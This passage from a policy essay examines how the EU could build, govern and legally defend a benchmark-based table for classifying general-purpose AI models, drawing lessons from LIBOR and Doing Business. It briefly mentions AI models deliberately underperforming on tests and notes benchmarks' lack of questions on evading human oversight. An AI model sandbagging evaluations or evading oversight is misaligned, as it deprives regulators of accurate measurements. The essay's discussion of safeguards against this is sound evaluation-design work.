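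Dividing the tasks among several bodies gives some of the same protection while keeping a single official score. Global bank rules already work this way. The Basel Committee designs the scoring method, national supervisors collect the banks' figures, and the Financial Stability Board publishes the list.

Two proposals would give part of the job of maintaining the table for AI to a specialised group. *Benchmarks Matter*, the ARC Prize Foundation's response to a 2025 White House request for ideas, called for a federal benchmarking hub inside NIST or another agency. The hub would coordinate testing across the government, maintain a set of important benchmarks and report regularly to policymakers, but it would not classify models. It would draw on the work of existing laboratories, non-profits and open-source groups. The foundation makes the ARC-AGI tests, so it could expect some of the work,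 but the reasoning is sound, since good tests come from many places and no single agency could write them all.

The Joint Research Centre has received a proposal for an expert group. Experts who meet a few times a year could choose and retire benchmarks, but they couldn't run hundreds of tests. The AI Act's scientific panel, which according to Uuk is now chaired by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, could supply the members. It would be hard to find people who know the newest models well but have no recent ties to the companies that build them, so members would at least have to declare their interests and stay out of decisions about former employers.

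For the EU, a workable division might look like this:

| Task | Who could do it | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | A group drawn from the scientific panel | Published reasons and declared interests |
| Running tests | The Joint Research Centre, with hired testers | The AI Office's legal power to demand access |
| Computing scores | The Joint Research Centre, with public code | A university or non-profit repeats the calculation |
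| Publishing scores | The Joint Research Centre | Copies of all data with a second institution |
| Deciding legal consequences | The AI Office | Companies can challenge the decision in court |

The AI Act already allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf, so it could hire testers without a new law. Giving three tasks to the Joint Research Centre is a compromise, because a separate body for each would make interference harder but require more handovers. Each handover takes time, and the leading models gain more than a point a month on Epoch AI's index.

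Divided roles also make it easier for each body to blame another. If a reasoning model scores below chance because the testers set the output limit too low, the statisticians may accept the score without question, and the AI Office may do the same with the aggregate. The rules should therefore let each body send a result back, with a deadline for the reply, and should name one official who must resolve the matter before anyone classifies the model.

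## What makes the table legitimate?

Even if the right bodies share the work, a company in the regulated class can ask why it should accept the result. So can a citizen who thinks the table has missed a dangerous model. A convincing answer has to support three separate claims, each with its own test:

- The score measures what the law names. This is a claim about validity, and researchers can test it with data.
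- The procedure is fair and open to challenge. Judges can test this by asking whether the company saw the grounds for the decision, could answer them and could go to court.
- Someone with public authority answers for the value judgements. The test is whether elected representatives know who made those judgements and can overrule them.

A table can meet one standard of legitimacy and fail another. The Commission could compute an accurate capability score and still lose in court because it never showed the company the formula. Parliament and the Council could follow every procedure and still approve a set of tests that measures the wrong thing.

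### Does the score measure what the law names?

The AI Act names high-impact capabilities. Researchers use the term construct validity for how well a test captures an abstract quality like this.

Many benchmarks come with little evidence of validity, meaning evidence that they measure what they are supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) searched 46,114 papers from leading AI conferences and had 29 experts review the 445 that introduced suitable language-model benchmarks. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of the definitions were contested, which leaves about 41% of benchmarks with a widely accepted definition. Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence of validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

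The coding involved much judgement. When two reviewers coded the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The review also covers only conference papers, so it leaves out tests such as HumanEval, which OpenAI released as a preprint. The review's percentages may not hold for the few tests a regulator would choose.

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* comes from scientists at the Joint Research Centre, which also published the classification proposal. They started from one influential article, followed citations in both directions, and sorted the criticisms in about 110 papers into nine groups. Because they collected only critical papers, they can show how benchmarks fail but not how often. In one example, an AI model that seemed to recognise collapsed lungs on X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors had already inserted as treatment.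 Its performance fell by more than 20% on images without drains.

The scientists conclude that benchmarks can't be the only or main source of assurance about capability and safety. They also warn against using citation counts to decide which tests to trust. Researchers may cite a test mainly because it came out alongside a popular model. Hobbhahn and colleagues, however, treat more than 100 citations as a sign of acceptance. Citations are therefore a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but each test on it still needs its own validity check.

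In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) show one way to check whether benchmark labels are meaningful. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, grouped the benchmarks by what they claimed to measure, and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. If the labels are meaningful, two reasoning tests should rank the models more similarly than a reasoning test and a knowledge test do.

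For most capability tests, that wasn't the case. The team also hid a fifth of the models' individual answers and tried to predict them, first assuming that each model had one ability across a pair of benchmarks, then assuming a separate ability for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, assuming separate abilities improved the predictions by 0.011 when one test was labelled reasoning and the other knowledge, and by 0.016 when both were labelled reasoning. The improvement was 0.062 when one test checked whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they refuse harmless ones, which are different qualities.

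These results support using a single score for general capability. They also make finely tuned weights harder to defend, because an expert who gives reasoning 30% and knowledge 20% is distinguishing between labels that the tests can't separate. The study did not control for general ability, which may hide smaller differences between skills. It also left out multi-turn tasks, so it provides no evidence about agents.

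Safety tests agreed with each other much less. Models' rankings on one test of bias or refusal often had almost no relation to their rankings on another test of the same concept, perhaps because those concepts are so broad. BBQ, often the only bias test that developers report, produced rankings closer to those of reasoning tests than to those of other bias tests. A model that reasons badly can give the same stereotyped answer as a biased one. Vanschoren's second trigger would use safety benchmarks for other risks, such as cyberattacks. The regulator should compare their rankings in the same way before setting legal limits.

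Sharing a test format predicted that two benchmarks would rank models similarly about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Two of the four benchmarks in the proposal's worked example are multiple-choice. The table should include several formats, because a table that relied on one would partly measure how well models handle that format.

A table can also leave out important abilities altogether. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared six well-known benchmarks with the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. They used an AI model to sort 194,955 questions by the capabilities and tendencies that the code lists:

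| Capability or tendency | Questions that test it |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state false information as fact) | 104,640 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance (a question can count under both).

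The study shows that these benchmarks are nearly useless for detecting several of the most serious dangers, but not that they are invalid for measuring general capability, which is what matters under Article 51. It also left out coding and mathematics tests, which make up half of the proposal's worked example. About 100,000 of the questions are practice questions that come with MMLU and don't count towards its score.

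The zero counts are less certain than they look. The AI model's labels agreed well with human experts' labels on a sample of 597 questions. But if the model's counts are right, a sample of that size would contain on average only about 0.1 questions on cyberattacks. The check could therefore hardly show whether the model recognises rare categories.

A regulator could test its table before giving the scores legal effect. It could ask researchers to name the most advanced models without seeing the scores, then check whether those models rank highest. It could also check whether the scores predict results on tasks outside the table, as Epoch AI and Google DeepMind did with METR's time horizons. Either check would probably have exposed the DeepSeek-R1 error.

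### What must the Commission show a company?

Several protections apply to almost any EU decision against a company. Under Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights, the company can state its views before the decision and see its file, and the Commission must give reasons. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the company then has two months to ask the EU courts to annul the decision.

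The AI Act adds some rights, but they are poorly suited to classification by score. Under the European Commission's text of Article 52, a provider can argue that its model is an exception, but no clause clearly covers a provider that thinks its score is wrong. Only providers of designated models have a right to a later reassessment.

The courts' powers also vary. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them. On other complex technical decisions, EU judges usually leave the Commission some discretion. They check the facts, the reasons and the procedure, and look for obvious errors of judgement. A company would struggle to persuade them that mathematics should count for 25% instead of 29%. It would have a better chance with evidence that a test run was broken or that it was never shown the method.

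A merger case shows how much the second point can matter. In 2013 the Commission stopped the delivery company UPS from buying its rival TNT Express, based largely on an economic model that predicted higher prices. The Commission had substantially changed the model after showing UPS an earlier version. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-265/17 P Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019) upheld the annulment of that decision. UPS only had to prove that it had lost even a slight chance to defend itself better, not that the outcome would have been different.

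If the courts applied the same reasoning to AI scores, the Commission would have to disclose its formula, weights and test settings, and any changes it made to them before deciding. A company near the threshold, such as Alibaba with Qwen2.5-72B in the proposal's table, could easily show that it had lost a slight chance.

The detailed hearing rules currently cover fines but not classification. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider access to the file and at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings in a case that may end in a fine. A provider that disputed its classification and ignored the extra duties might not get these rights until it faced a fine. The Charter would protect it earlier, but it sets no fixed deadlines or detailed rules on documents.

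The Commission can even keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if the case is urgent and there appears to be an infringement. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association for technology companies, objected to this power in the April draft, arguing that the AI Act gives the Commission no such power over models and that the draft gave providers no right to be heard. The final version keeps the power, and the article that grants it doesn't mention a hearing. CCIA Europe is defending its members' interests, but its point about hearings is sound, because a single faulty score could make a provider appear to be breaking the law.

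A score-based system needs its own short procedure. The AI Office could send the provider a preliminary score with the test records, allow 21 days for a reply, retest if the reply raises a serious doubt, and then issue a decision with reasons. At the recent pace, the leading ECI score rises by less than a point in 21 days, so the delay would be acceptable.

Providers will rarely complain about a score that is too low. The scientific panel can help with those errors, since the European Commission's *Article 90* lets it send the AI Office a reasoned alert when it suspects that a model belongs in the class.

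### Can a company challenge a secret test?

Hidden questions help catch contamination and deliberate underperformance, but a company can't check a test it has never seen. The regulation on fines already contains a workable compromise. A company can name outside lawyers and technical experts, who may normally read the Commission's file without redactions. They can't work for the company or pass on what they learn, and the Commission can restrict their reading of sensitive documents to its premises.

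In a dispute over a score, the outside experts could read the questions, the model's answers and the marks. They could check for errors in the answer keys and for wrong answers marked as correct. The company would get their conclusions but not the questions.

They would also need the reference model's records, because a company that wants to leave the class can argue that its own score is too high or that the threshold is too low. If the proposal's table had used DeepSeek's higher result for GPT-4o, the threshold would have risen enough to release Qwen2.5-72B, so Alibaba's best defence would have been to question the test of OpenAI's model. The reference model's records may contain a competitor's confidential information, which is another reason to use outside experts.

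Every challenge lets more people see the questions. The regulation requires experts to report any job they take with the company or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years afterwards, but they may still remember the questions. The authority should therefore retire the questions after a dispute and replace them. If it has a spare hidden set of the same difficulty, it could publish the disputed questions and retest both models on the spare set. That would cost more, but anyone, including the company, could then check the old test.

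The authority also has to keep the provider from copying the questions during the test. The regulation lets the Commission require a provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access to the model.

### Who may set the weights?

Under Article 290 of the same Treaty, a law can give the Commission the power to supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts. The law must define the aims, content, scope and duration of that power. The article names only the Commission, so the Commission must adopt any delegated act on benchmarks, even if someone else drafts it.

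The Meroni doctrine may prevent the Commission from delegating the choice of weights to another body. The doctrine is named after an Italian steel company that won a case in 1958 against the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a predecessor of the Commission. The High Authority had handed a scheme for equalising the price of scrap metal to private bodies. *Eroding Meroni* (Simoncini, 2025) explains that the Court of Justice allowed an institution to delegate "clearly defined executive powers" under its own supervision and subject to court review, but not discretion so wide that the other body would be making economic policy.

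The courts have since become more flexible. In 2014 the Court of Justice let the EU's securities regulator intervene in short selling (bets that a price will fall), because the law set clear conditions, the work required expertise and courts could review the decisions. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, reports that the Court has also confirmed the Board's power to decide on its own not to take over a failing bank. Budinska's *Another Piece of the Puzzle of the Non-Delegation Doctrine?* describes that case as a test of when an EU agency may receive discretionary powers.

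The Court doesn't accept that calling a decision technical removes the discretion in it. In a case about the Spanish bank Banco Popular, it held that the technical and discretionary parts of a rescue plan were "inextricably linked". They are also linked in the choice of benchmark weights, because a statistical weighting can determine who has legal duties.

No court seems to have applied these principles to AI benchmarks, but they suggest different answers for different arrangements:

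- An expert group could propose weights for the Commission to adopt. This is probably lawful, and EU financial agencies already draft technical standards this way. The Commission should give its own reasons, because critics of the Banco Popular procedure complained that it could simply refer to the agency's.
- An expert group could set the weights itself within limits. The narrower the limits, the safer this is, because the group's choice then affects fewer models.
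- The law could refer to a private index and accept all its future changes. This is the riskiest option, since the 1958 case also involved private bodies. If a legal threshold had used the Artificial Analysis index, the company would have changed the law twice in 2026 just by raising the weight of agent tasks and then lowering it again.

The Commission could reduce the last risk by adopting one dated version of an index, so that later changes would have no legal effect until the Commission approved them. It could also pay a private organisation to calculate scores from a fixed formula, which is close to the kind of executive task that the Meroni judgment allows.

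### Are weights a technical or a political choice?

There is a good case for treating the choice of weights as a technical matter. In the proposal's data, reasonable changes to the weights affect very few models, and specialists know best which tests are faulty or redundant. Public consultation takes time and gives companies a chance to lobby for weights that suit them.

Specialists can't determine from data how many points in mathematics should make up for a lost point in programming, or whether wrongly burdening a company is worse than missing a dangerous model. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* finds strong agreement among critics that benchmarks reflect their makers' values, including their views on what is worth measuring. An official who adds a cybersecurity test has decided that cybersecurity risks deserve more weight, and people can reasonably disagree.

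The purpose of the score is a political decision, but most of the calculation is technical. The Commission should consult the public on which abilities count, the minimum weight for each, and how to treat uncertain cases. Specialists could then choose the tests and calculate the exact weights within those limits. Another full consultation would be needed only when the purpose or limits change, perhaps at the review of the method every three years.

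The Commission should settle the principles before it runs the tests, because if people comment after seeing the scores, each company will argue for whatever weights keep it out of the class. When it sends the delegated act to Parliament and the Council, it should include a list of existing models that would enter or leave the class. Members could then see the effect of the weights before deciding whether to object.

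Consultation can favour organisations with staff to write long replies, and AI developers have far more such staff than patient groups or small software firms. The Commission should publish the arguments and explain why it accepted or rejected them, rather than count replies as votes. The explanation has to be public because a company facing a fine has a right to see the file, but that right doesn't cover the scientific panel's internal documents. If the panel recorded its reasons for the weights only in its minutes, the company might never see them.

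### Whose languages and tasks count?

The EU has 24 official languages, but the four benchmarks in the proposal's worked example use only English questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* reports that safety tests are also almost entirely in English. Desai and colleagues left out tests that don't use English or the Latin alphabet, so their study can't show whether its results hold for other languages.

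An English-only table could miss a model that works better in another language, although English may often be enough for measuring general capability because most leading models are strong in it. Suppose a Chinese model scores 40% on GPQA-diamond in English and 46% on an equally hard Chinese version. Those six points would add 0.20 to the aggregate score under the proposal's formula, almost four times the gap between GPT-4o and Mistral Large.

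The legal test is what a model can do, so the regulator should probably use its score in its best language. Taking the highest score from tests in several languages would overstate its ability, because one score may be high by luck. The regulator could instead use a small set of questions to find the model's strongest language, then run the official test in it. It would also have to check that translation hadn't made the questions easier or harder.

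For safety tests, a model's result in its weakest language may matter more than its average across languages. A model might resist manipulation in English but not in Estonian, and the average would hide this. Such tests need separate results for each language.

The choice of tasks raises similar questions. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* cites a study that compared medical benchmarks with what clinicians said they needed. Most of the benchmarks didn't meet those needs, and none covered the tasks clinicians requested most urgently. The review also notes that a few elite institutions created most of the dominant benchmarks. A classification score is meant to find the most advanced models, so it doesn't have to represent every profession. But if its makers test mainly what they know well, they may overlook an advanced model with different strengths. Asking hospitals, public services and speakers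 of smaller languages to propose tasks would help them find what their tests miss.

### How LIBOR failed

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was supposed to show how much it cost banks to borrow from each other. Britain's Wheatley Review estimated in 2012 that contracts worth at least $300 trillion depended on it. Each day a panel of banks estimated their own borrowing costs. For a panel of 16, the administrator dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the other eight.

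Banks had two reasons to distort the estimates used to set LIBOR. First, their traders held contracts that gained or lost money when the rate moved. If one of the eight banks with the middle estimates changed its estimate by 0.08 percentage points and stayed in the middle, LIBOR moved by 0.01 points, worth $250,000 on $10 billion of three-month contracts. Second, some banks reported low borrowing costs during the financial crisis to look healthier. AI developers would likewise have to weigh their reputation against the direct effect of a score on their business.

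The British Bankers' Association, which represented the banks, ran LIBOR. In 2012 British and American authorities fined Barclays about $450 million for manipulating the rate, and other banks later paid large fines.

In 2013 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) published 19 principles for financial benchmarks. They require administrators to manage conflicts of interest, publish their method, consult users before major changes, handle complaints and keep records for five years. They also give data from real transactions priority over estimates. The EU's Benchmarks Regulation, which has applied since 2018, made many of these ideas law. It also lets supervisors compel banks to keep contributing to a critical benchmark, and requires regulated firms that use a benchmark to plan for what they will do if it is discontinued.

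### How Doing Business failed

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. Governments set targets for their rank, and the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, used some of the data to help decide which countries could receive grants.

The bank paused the report in 2020 after finding irregularities and ended it in September 2021. WilmerHale, a law firm the bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had changed China's data in the 2018 edition under pressure from senior management, while the bank wanted China's support for a capital increase. The changes raised China's score by almost one point out of 100 and its rank from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her role.

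The banks that supplied LIBOR's data distorted it, whereas the World Bank distorted the data in its own Doing Business report to please a country it was ranking. Publishing the method didn't prevent this, because staff could look at a draft result and then reconsider the data behind it. The World Bank also sold governments advice on improving their business rules, and an outside panel said it shouldn't score countries while selling them this advice.

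### Which remedies carry over?

| Remedy | Would it work for a table of AI scores? |
|---|---|
| Keep people with a financial stake away from the data | Yes, if the authority runs the decisive tests itself |
| Publish the method and consult before changing it | Yes, but the hidden questions must stay secret |
| Keep full records | Yes, including every answer, setting and correction |
| Compel companies to contribute | Yes, because the AI Office can demand access to models |
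| Ban the maintainer from selling advice to those it scores | Yes |
| Replace estimates with real transactions | Only in part |
| Stop publishing one overall score | No |

Preventing what happened at Doing Business would take a few more rules. The maintainer should fix its method before it sees any results, log every contact with companies and governments about a score, and protect staff who refuse to change one. Once a draft score exists, the maintainer should correct errors only by a written procedure that applies to every model. Otherwise officials could look for mistakes to correct in one company's results until its model crossed the threshold, and leave similar mistakes in a rival's.

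The reform that finally replaced LIBOR is harder to copy. American contracts now mostly use a rate calculated from more than a trillion dollars of actual overnight loans a day. Tests run by the authority are better evidence than a developer's own report, much as real loans are better evidence than a bank's estimate. But while each loan has an interest rate that can simply be recorded, a model's capability score always depends on the choice of tests and weights, however good the data.

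The World Bank's new report, Business Ready, gives countries separate scores by topic and has no overall ranking. This reduces the pressure on any one number, and a regulator could publish separate scores too. But the regulator would still have to decide whether each model is in the class, so some threshold will always attract pressure.

A regulator also can't just stop publishing its table, as the World Bank did. If the Commission withdrew a discredited table, the law would still require it to classify models, and it would have to rely on the compute presumption and individual designations. Since the compute threshold is outdated, the Commission should name a fallback in advance, such as the last version of the table that passed an outside audit.
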